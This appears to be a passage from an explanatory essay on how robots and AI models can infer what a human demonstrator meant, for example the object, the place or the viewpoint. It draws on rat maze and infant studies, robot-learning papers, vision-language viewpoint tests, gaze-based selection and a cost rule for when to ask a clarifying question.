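Rats face a similar choice in a maze shaped like a plus sign. A rat always starts in the south arm and finds food in the east arm, so both "turn right at the centre" and "go to where the food was" fit its experience. The experimenter then starts the rat in the north arm. If it turns right again, it enters the west arm, but if it goes to where the food was, it turns left into the east arm.

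The psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues used mazes of this kind in 1946 to test whether rats naturally learn places or turns. The debate went on for about a decade. Frank Restle concluded in a 1957 review, which Li and Gleitman quote, that rats use whatever relevant cues they have and aren't naturally one kind of learner or the other. They tend to go to the same place when there are plenty of stable landmarks around the maze, and to repeat the same turn when there aren't.

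The amount of training also matters. In 1996, Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats from one starting arm and tested them from the opposite arm. After 8 days, most rats went to the place where the food had been, but after 16, most made the turn they had practised.

Before each test, the researchers injected some of the rats with an anaesthetic that temporarily silenced part of the brain. Silencing the hippocampus on day 8 removed the preference for the place. Silencing the caudate nucleus, a region involved in habits, on day 16 made rats go to the place again. They evidently still remembered where the food was, but had come to make the practised turn out of habit. Similarly, the robot model could find a moved object once researchers blocked the route that sent its arm to the old position.

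Every training run started in the same arm and fitted both rules equally well, so better evidence can't explain the change between the two tests. More practice apparently changed which rule the rats used. If a robot's learning has a similar tendency to turn a goal into a habit, repeating the same demonstration many times may change which rule the robot uses, even though the repeats add no evidence about which one the trainer meant.

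### Is there a natural default?

These experiments seem to disagree about whether place matters, but they separate different readings:

| Experiment | What moves | Choice it tests | Readings it leaves together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped toys | The toys | The object or its place | The place in the room and the place on the actor's left |
| Row of animals | The person | Left and right or the surroundings | A compass direction and the direction of a fixed landmark |
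| Plus-shaped maze | The rat | A turn or a place | The place in the room and the place near a fixed landmark |

The finding that infants expect a hand to follow a ball doesn't contradict the finding that rats go to a place. The rats had no visible object to follow, and the food had always been in the same arm of the maze.

The evidence that observers assume by default that a goal is about an object is fairly consistent. When a person reaches for one of two different-looking things, observers from about five months of age usually expect her to want that thing wherever it is placed. For the two blocks, this favours reading the goal as "whatever is red" or "that very block" over "the block on my left".

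When position matters, the two readings conflict. Linda Acredolo and her colleagues tested infants in much the same way as the rats. In one study that Li and Gleitman describe, 9-month-olds learned that something interesting would appear on one side of a table, and the researchers then turned the infants halfway around. In an unfamiliar laboratory or a cluttered office, most infants reached to the same side of their body as before. At home, most reached to the right place. So landmarks alone weren't enough, and the infants also needed to be familiar with the room.

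Other apes tend to prefer relations to the surroundings. Haun, Rapold and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive cladistics and cultural override in Hominid spatial cognition*, gave the same kind of hiding task to people and to other great apes. They argue that great apes share an inherited preference for relations to the surroundings, and that language and culture can override it in humans. On this view, Dutch people learn to prefer their own left and right. But the infants in the unfamiliar office were too young to have learned this preference from Dutch or English, so it can't come only from language.

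These experiments show what observers expect or what learners do, but the robot's problem is to infer what demonstrators mean. Demonstrators may intend the object as the goal less often than observers assume, especially when they are laying a table or tidying a shelf, where the arrangement is the purpose.

For such tasks, a robot would need to know its user's default. If a Dutch user lays out a row of tools with the hammer on the left and asks for the same row on the bench behind her, she probably wants the hammer on the left again. If the left end of the first row pointed uphill, a user in Tenejapa may want the hammer at the uphill end again, which is now on the right.

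## How can the intended reading be conveyed or found out?

Even the most common reading will sometimes be wrong. A robot that assumes people care about particular objects will misplace the forks when somebody shows it how to lay a table. To do better, it needs information about that person's goal, which can come from more examples, words, a glance, or the answer to a question. A designer who already knows the intended reading can also build it into the training data.

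### Rearranging the demonstrations

The robots that kept reaching for an object's old place had rarely seen it anywhere else. Singh and Kanjilal therefore rearranged the LIBERO demonstrations by program before they trained their model, RageVLA. The program cuts each recording into phases, such as approaching, grasping and placing, and notes which object the gripper is dealing with in each phase. It then puts every object somewhere else on the table, usually at random, and computes a new path for the gripper:

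T̃ₑ = T̃ₒ Tₒ⁻¹ Tₑ

Each T is a pose, meaning a position and an orientation. Tₑ is the gripper's recorded pose, Tₒ is the object's old pose and T̃ₒ is its new one. The product Tₒ⁻¹Tₑ is the gripper's pose relative to the object. Multiplying it by T̃ₒ recreates that relative pose wherever the object now lies.

Suppose the gripper stopped ten centimetres south of a block at (−1,1), and the program moves the block to (2,3) and rotates it 90 degrees anticlockwise. The rotation turns south into east, so the gripper must now stop ten centimetres east of the block, at (2.1,3). The program runs the new paths in a simulator and keeps only those that complete the task. This process turned the 6,500 human demonstrations in LIBERO into more than 130,000 training examples. Nearly all of them move the target, which an example must do to distinguish a goal about an object from a goal about a place.

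On the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, which moves objects and changes tasks, RageVLA scored 0.72 on average. π₀.₅, the best earlier vision-language-action model in the benchmark's public ranking, scored 0.53. These averages include tests in which a robot can succeed by repeating its old movements. When objects traded places, RageVLA succeeded 59% of the time and π₀.₅ 21%.

RageVLA's controller receives a list of the objects and their positions, which a separate network extracts from the camera image. In one test, Singh and Kanjilal gave each object on the list another object's position but left the images unchanged. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, which wouldn't have happened if the robot had been repeating a memorised path. But they tested the new data and the list only in combination, so it's unclear how much each contributed, and all the tests were in simulation with a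 single training run.

The program applies a fixed rule without determining what the demonstrator meant. The transformation T̃ₒTₒ⁻¹ carries the object to its new pose, and the formula also applies it to the gripper's path, so the rule is equivariant: the path moves with the object. If the demonstrator had meant "that place in the room", the right program would have moved the objects and left the path unchanged. The designers could choose the equivariant rule because LIBERO's instructions mostly name objects.

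The designers had to make an exception for relational instructions, such as picking up "the bowl next to the plate". They moved objects only a little in these tasks, because the phrase no longer describes any bowl if the bowl and the plate land at opposite ends of the table. They also decided that a goal region such as the front of the stove should move with the stove. Both decisions assume a particular reading of the instruction.

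### Examples chosen to inform

A human demonstrator can rearrange the scene too, if she realises her example is ambiguous. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) studied teachers that anticipate how the learner will interpret a demonstration. The teacher and learner were both simulated robot arms, and the goals were arrangements of three coloured blocks.

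For example, a teacher wants the blue block beside the green one. The red and green blocks start close together, and the blue one is further away. If the teacher moves the blue block to the green one, it also ends up close to the red one, so the goal is ambiguous. If the teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead, the red block stays behind and the goal is clear.

The learner infers the goal with Bayes' rule. If a demonstration d consists of actions a₁, a₂ and so on, taken in states s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability of a goal g is

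P(g | d) ∝ P(g) · π(a₁ | s₁, g) · π(a₂ | s₂, g) · …

where the learner uses its own policy π to estimate how likely each action would be under that goal. Suppose that three goals are equally likely at first: blue beside green, blue beside red, and all three together. With either of the first two goals, a teacher moves the blue block half the time and its intended neighbour otherwise. With the third goal, it always moves the blue block. If the learner sees the blue block move, the goals have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. If it sees the green block move to the blue one, only the first goal is possible.

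Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a naive teacher only to reach its goals. Another teacher received an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its own demonstration. The team tested both in 500 situations where a single demonstration could achieve two goals at once. The naive teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous in 64% of these situations, compared with 9% for the other teacher.

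With 100 demonstrations per goal, an ordinary learner inferred the naive teacher's goal correctly 31% of the time and the clearer teacher's goal 50% of the time. A learner that had practised recognising its own goals from its own movements reached 61% with the naive teacher and 69% with the clearer one. The learner's practice therefore helped more than a clearer teacher did.

These agents had advantages that a person and a robot may lack. They shared the same list of 35 goals, and the teacher told the learner after each guess whether it was right. The teacher also judged how clear an example was by what it would have inferred from it. A person who does this may overlook the readings that the robot favours.

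Even a careful teacher has to give a second demonstration after the two blocks are swapped, because whichever block she takes first is also on one side of her.

### Which frame of reference varies least?

If a robot has several demonstrations, it can look for the frame of reference in which they are most alike. *Generalizing Robot Imitation Learning with Invariant Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2018) describes a standard way of doing this. The robot expresses each recorded position ξ in every candidate frame j:

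ξ⁽ʲ⁾ = Aⱼ⁻¹(ξ − bⱼ)

where bⱼ is the frame's origin and Aⱼ its orientation. It then computes the average position in each frame and how much the positions vary around it.

A one-dimensional case shows how this can distinguish a block from a place. A block lies somewhere along the edge of a table, and the demonstrator reaches for it three times. All positions are in centimetres from the left end of the table, except in the last column:

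| Demonstration | Block | Gripper | Gripper, measured from the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

In the table's frame, the gripper's average position is 50 and its variance, the average squared distance from that position, is about 581. In the block's frame, the average is 0 and the variance is 0.67, so the gripper evidently followed the block.

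Now the block lies at 110. The block's frame puts the target at 110, and the table's frame puts it at 50. The usual method treats each as a bell curve and multiplies the curves. The peak of the product is an average of the two positions, weighted by the inverse of their variances:

(110/0.67 + 50/581) / (1/0.67 + 1/581) ≈ 109.9

The robot reaches almost exactly for the block without anyone having told it which frame to use.

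This works only because the block moved between demonstrations. If the block had been at 49, 50 and 51, and the gripper at 50, 49 and 51, the variance would be 0.67 in both frames, and the robot would weight them equally. With the block at 110, the robot would reach for 80, where there is nothing. The product would have a variance of 0.33, narrower than either curve, so the robot would be more confident about the empty spot than it would be about the target from either frame alone.

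A robot can avoid such compromises by discarding frames. *Generalized Task-Parameterized Skill Learning* (2017) removes a frame if the demonstrations have no consistent features in it, and searches for the most relevant frames by trying each one alone and then adding others. But in the second set of demonstrations, the gripper's position is equally consistent in both frames, so comparing variances gives no reason to discard either. *VIDP* (2026) notes that the usual method also can't reliably separate nearby movements in opposite directions.

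The method also needs a list of candidate frames. In the 2018 paper, the user chooses them based on knowledge of the task and usually attaches them to objects, tools or locations. If the user forgets to attach one to the demonstrator, the robot can't learn that the target was always on the demonstrator's left. And if a frame is attached to the red block and the blocks are later repainted, someone must still decide whether the frame belongs on the block that is now red or on the original one.

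### Testing candidate goals

Other programs list possible goals and let the user rule some of them out. Netanyahu and colleagues, whose program learned too little from a single demonstration, describe a goal as a set of relations between pairs of objects. For each pair, the goal may depend on the distance, the direction, both, or neither. Their method, Graph-based Equivalence Mappings, starts by assuming that every pair matters and then tries to loosen this assumption.

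Suppose that the program considers dropping the square from the goal. It looks for an arrangement s that makes

R_new(s) − λR_old(s)

as large as possible, where R_new and R_old measure how well s satisfies the goal with and without the proposed change, and λ is a constant. Such an arrangement is good if the square is irrelevant and bad if it matters, so it separates the two hypotheses. The program builds the arrangement and asks the user whether it is acceptable. If she says yes, the program adopts the new goal, and otherwise it goes back to the old one.

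Three objects form three pairs, and each pair has four options, so there are 4³ = 64 possible goals. Six yes-or-no questions could in principle identify the right one, since 2⁶ = 64. The program asks more than six because it tests one proposal at a time and must also learn details such as how close is close enough.

Netanyahu and colleagues tried it with three people, each of whom answered 30 questions about one task. Each question took about a minute, mostly because the program retrained itself between questions. The program correctly found that only the distance between two circles mattered. In tests with a simulated user, randomly chosen questions worked much less well.

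Half an hour is a long time to spend explaining one goal. The list of candidates also has gaps. It describes objects only by position and orientation, so it leaves out colour. It also leaves out the user's standpoint unless somebody adds her to the scene as another object. Without that, the program could never arrive at "the block on my left", however many questions it asked.

Costinescu and Burschka represent a goal by a range of values instead of a single state. After a user pours milk into a bowl, their system asks her which changes count. She picks the amount of milk and sets its limits. The demonstration ended with 0.3 litres in the bowl, and she allows anything from 0.28 to 0.32. She also replaces "this bowl" with "any liquid container", so that the goal applies to a kind of object instead of a particular one.

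This took ten questions. The number can grow with the product of the number of objects, the number of properties per object and the number of values needed to specify each range. Looking only at what changed between the two scenes keeps the number manageable, but the user has to choose from a technical menu, with options such as open intervals, closed intervals and unions of intervals.

### Whose left?

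It is often quicker to state the goal in words. "Take whatever is red" rules out the other three readings of the two-block example. But a phrase about position may replace one ambiguity with another.

*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three frames of reference for a phrase such as "the ball to the left of the car". "Left" can mean the speaker's left, the listener's left or the car's own left. If the car faces the speaker, its left is on her right. According to research cited in *From Speech-to-Spatial* (2026), people use different frames and can misunderstand each other when their frames don't match.

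Lee and colleagues tested nine vision-language models. When a question didn't mention a viewpoint, most models used the camera's, which fits the usual English convention. When the question specified the listener's or the object's viewpoint, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

The team also tested GPT-4o in 109 languages and found that it applied the English convention even where speakers prefer another. For example, an English speaker who says something is "in front of" a ball usually means it is between her and the ball, while a Hausa speaker usually means it is on the far side. GPT-4o tended to interpret the Hausa phrase as if it were English.

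Those models are old, but later tests have found a similar preference for the camera's view. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 103 openly available models a card with characters such as "81" on it and a toy monkey on the other side. They asked what the monkey saw, and 76% of the answers repeated the characters as they appeared from the camera.

Only 9% of the answers counted as correct, but this figure is hard to interpret. The scoring was based on the monkey seeing the characters upside down, as "18". That would make sense if the card lay flat between the monkey and the camera, but it stood upright with its back to the monkey.

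In a further test, 24 of the models recognised 90% of the time that the monkey's view differed from the camera's. When they had to rotate the characters without considering anyone's viewpoint, they were right 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests that many models can detect that another viewpoint matters but cannot work out what would be seen from it.

One remedy is to draw the viewpoint on the picture. Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LeRF*, trained models to find the person or object whose viewpoint the question specifies and to predict which way its front, left and top point. A simple program then draws these directions as three arrows on the picture, and the model uses them to answer, which improved results on several benchmarks. If the question needs only the camera's view, the model can skip the drawing. But the arrows help only once it is clear whose viewpoint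 to use, and an instruction like "the plant to the right of the sofa" doesn't specify that.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, worked on such instructions. Without naming a viewpoint, they asked five older models, including GPT-4o, where things were. At least 94% of the answers didn't name one either, so a listener couldn't tell whose left or right was meant. The team then trained a model to describe a scene from both the observer's viewpoint and that of an object in it, and used the model to guide a simulated robot.

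When an instruction didn't name a viewpoint, the training raised the robot's success rate from 56.7% to 78.3%, but the researchers counted only the object's right as correct. When a sofa faced the robot, the sofa's right was on the robot's left, and success rose from 0% to 100%. When a wheelchair faced away from the robot, both viewpoints gave the same answer, yet success fell from 100% to 50%.

In effect, the researchers taught the robot one of two reasonable readings. An English speaker who follows the convention Lee and colleagues describe would use "right" to mean her own right, so the trained robot would bring her the wrong plant. She could avoid the problem by saying "on your left" or "the one nearest the window".

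### Looking at the target

A user can also indicate an object without describing it. In *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user wears glasses that track where she is looking. When she says a keyword, the system cuts out the image of the object she is looking at and searches the robot's camera image for the object that looks most like it. It then outlines this object, so an instruction like "pick up the outlined object" is enough. The network that generates the robot's movements also receives the object's position and appearance directly.

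In ten tests on a humanoid robot, each involving a choice among objects, the robot chose the intended object 93% of the time. Three other systems that used the same underlying robot model but relied on words scored between 34% and 68%, even with the most specific descriptions available. Gaze can also indicate part of an object, such as the handle of a hammer, and the robot identified the correct part 80% of the time.

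The task was harder when the target changed while the robot was already moving. The robot then succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts, compared with only 4 and 5 for two of the other systems.

Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always look at what they want, since their gaze can drift or they may be exploring the scene. The keyword reduces this problem, because the system considers only where the user is looking when she says it. The system also matches objects by appearance, so it may confuse two blocks that look exactly alike, however steadily she looks at one.

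A user's gaze indicates a target in the present setting, not a rule for other settings. If she looks at the red block, that settles which block the robot should fetch now, but not which it should fetch tomorrow, after somebody has swapped the blocks. If she can look again tomorrow, the robot doesn't need the rule. But if she wants it to tidy up while she is out, a glance is as ambiguous as the original demonstration.

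### Two questions for four readings

If the robot already has a short list of readings, it can settle the matter by asking about changes to the scene. The two-block scene had four readings: "the block on my left", "whatever is red", "that very block" and "that place in the room". The robot first asks, "If the two blocks were swapped, should I take the red one?" The second question depends on the answer:

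| Answer about the swap | Next change, from the original scene | Second question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Repaint each block in the other's colour | Should I take the one that is now red? | Whatever is red | That very block |
| No | Move the robot to (0,2), facing south | Should I take the one that is now on my left? | The block on my left | That place in the room |

It takes two yes-or-no questions to be sure of telling four readings apart, because one question has only two answers. The robot starts with the swap because it is the only one of the three changes that splits the readings into two pairs.

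The robot can also prepare both questions in advance if it combines two changes in one of them. Suppose the robot moves to (0,2), facing south, and someone repaints the blocks. The block at (1,1) is then both red and on the robot's left, so "whatever is red" and "the block on my left" both select it. The other two readings select the block at (−1,1). The swap pairs the readings differently, so the answers to the two questions together identify one of the four readings, whichever question is answered first. A user could answer both on a form before she leaves the house.

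The robot can describe the changes in words, so nobody has to move or paint anything. But it has to say what happened to the blocks as well as how they look now, because swapping them and repainting them can make them look the same.

When one reading is much more likely than the rest, it is better to test that one first. Suppose that "whatever is red" has a probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each. The procedure in the table always takes two questions. If the robot asks about the repainting first, it is finished after one question 70% of the time. In the other 30% of cases, it needs one or two more questions to distinguish three equally likely readings, or 5/3 on average. The expected total is

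1 + 0.3 × 5/3 = 1.5

Mistakes matter more when there are so few questions. If the user has a 5% chance of answering each question wrongly, independently of the other, the chance that both answers are right is 0.95², or about 90%. If she wants something that isn't on the list, even correct answers will mislead the robot. For instance, a user who wants "the leftmost red one" would give the same answers as a user who wants "whatever is red".

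The user may also not have decided yet. She may first consider a swap when the robot asks about it, just as landmarks made Li and Gleitman's students notice that "the same" was ambiguous. If she has no preference, "I don't mind" is a more useful answer than a forced yes or no, because the robot can then take whichever block is easier to reach.

### Ask or act?

Before it asks, the robot should check whether the readings differ in which block they select in its present setting. If the blocks are where they were in the demonstration, all four readings select the same block, so a question would take time without changing what the robot does. If the user is about to leave and the blocks are likely to move, the robot might still ask.

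If the readings disagree, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more, on average, than the question. Let p be the probability that the robot's best guess is right, w the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of a question that would settle the matter. The robot should ask if

(1 − p)w > c

Suppose that p is 0.75, that fetching the wrong block wastes a minute and that answering a question takes ten seconds. Guessing then wastes 0.25 × 60 = 15 seconds on average, so the robot should ask. If it could correct a mistake in 20 seconds, guessing would waste only 5 seconds on average, so it should take the more likely block.

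For an action that can't be undone, w can be much larger. A robot that picks up an orange pepper instead of a radish can put the pepper back, unless it has already diced it. It also matters whether anyone notices the mistake. If the user watches the robot's first attempt, her correction tells it what she wanted, so it makes that mistake only once. But if she is out all day, the robot may repeat the mistake in every room.

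The robot can sometimes act while it waits for an answer, by starting with steps that suit every reading. Suppose that the blocks have been swapped and the robot stands at (0,0), about 1.41 metres from each. It asks its question and drives half a metre north while it waits. Whichever block she wants is then another 1.12 metres away, so the whole trip is 1.62 metres, only 20 centimetres longer than the direct route. In the kitchen, the robot could similarly wash both vegetables while it waits, and leave the knife until last.

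Heading for a point between the targets helps only while the robot can still turn towards one of them. If it keeps averaging the readings until the end, it reaches for an empty spot, as it did when it weighted the block's frame and the table's frame equally.

Sometimes the robot can satisfy two readings at once. If the user wants a block handed to her, it can bring both blocks and let her take one, though this requires a second trip. This doesn't work if she asked for only one block to be put on the shelf, or if the robot has one cup of coffee and can't tell whether it is for Ann or Ben.
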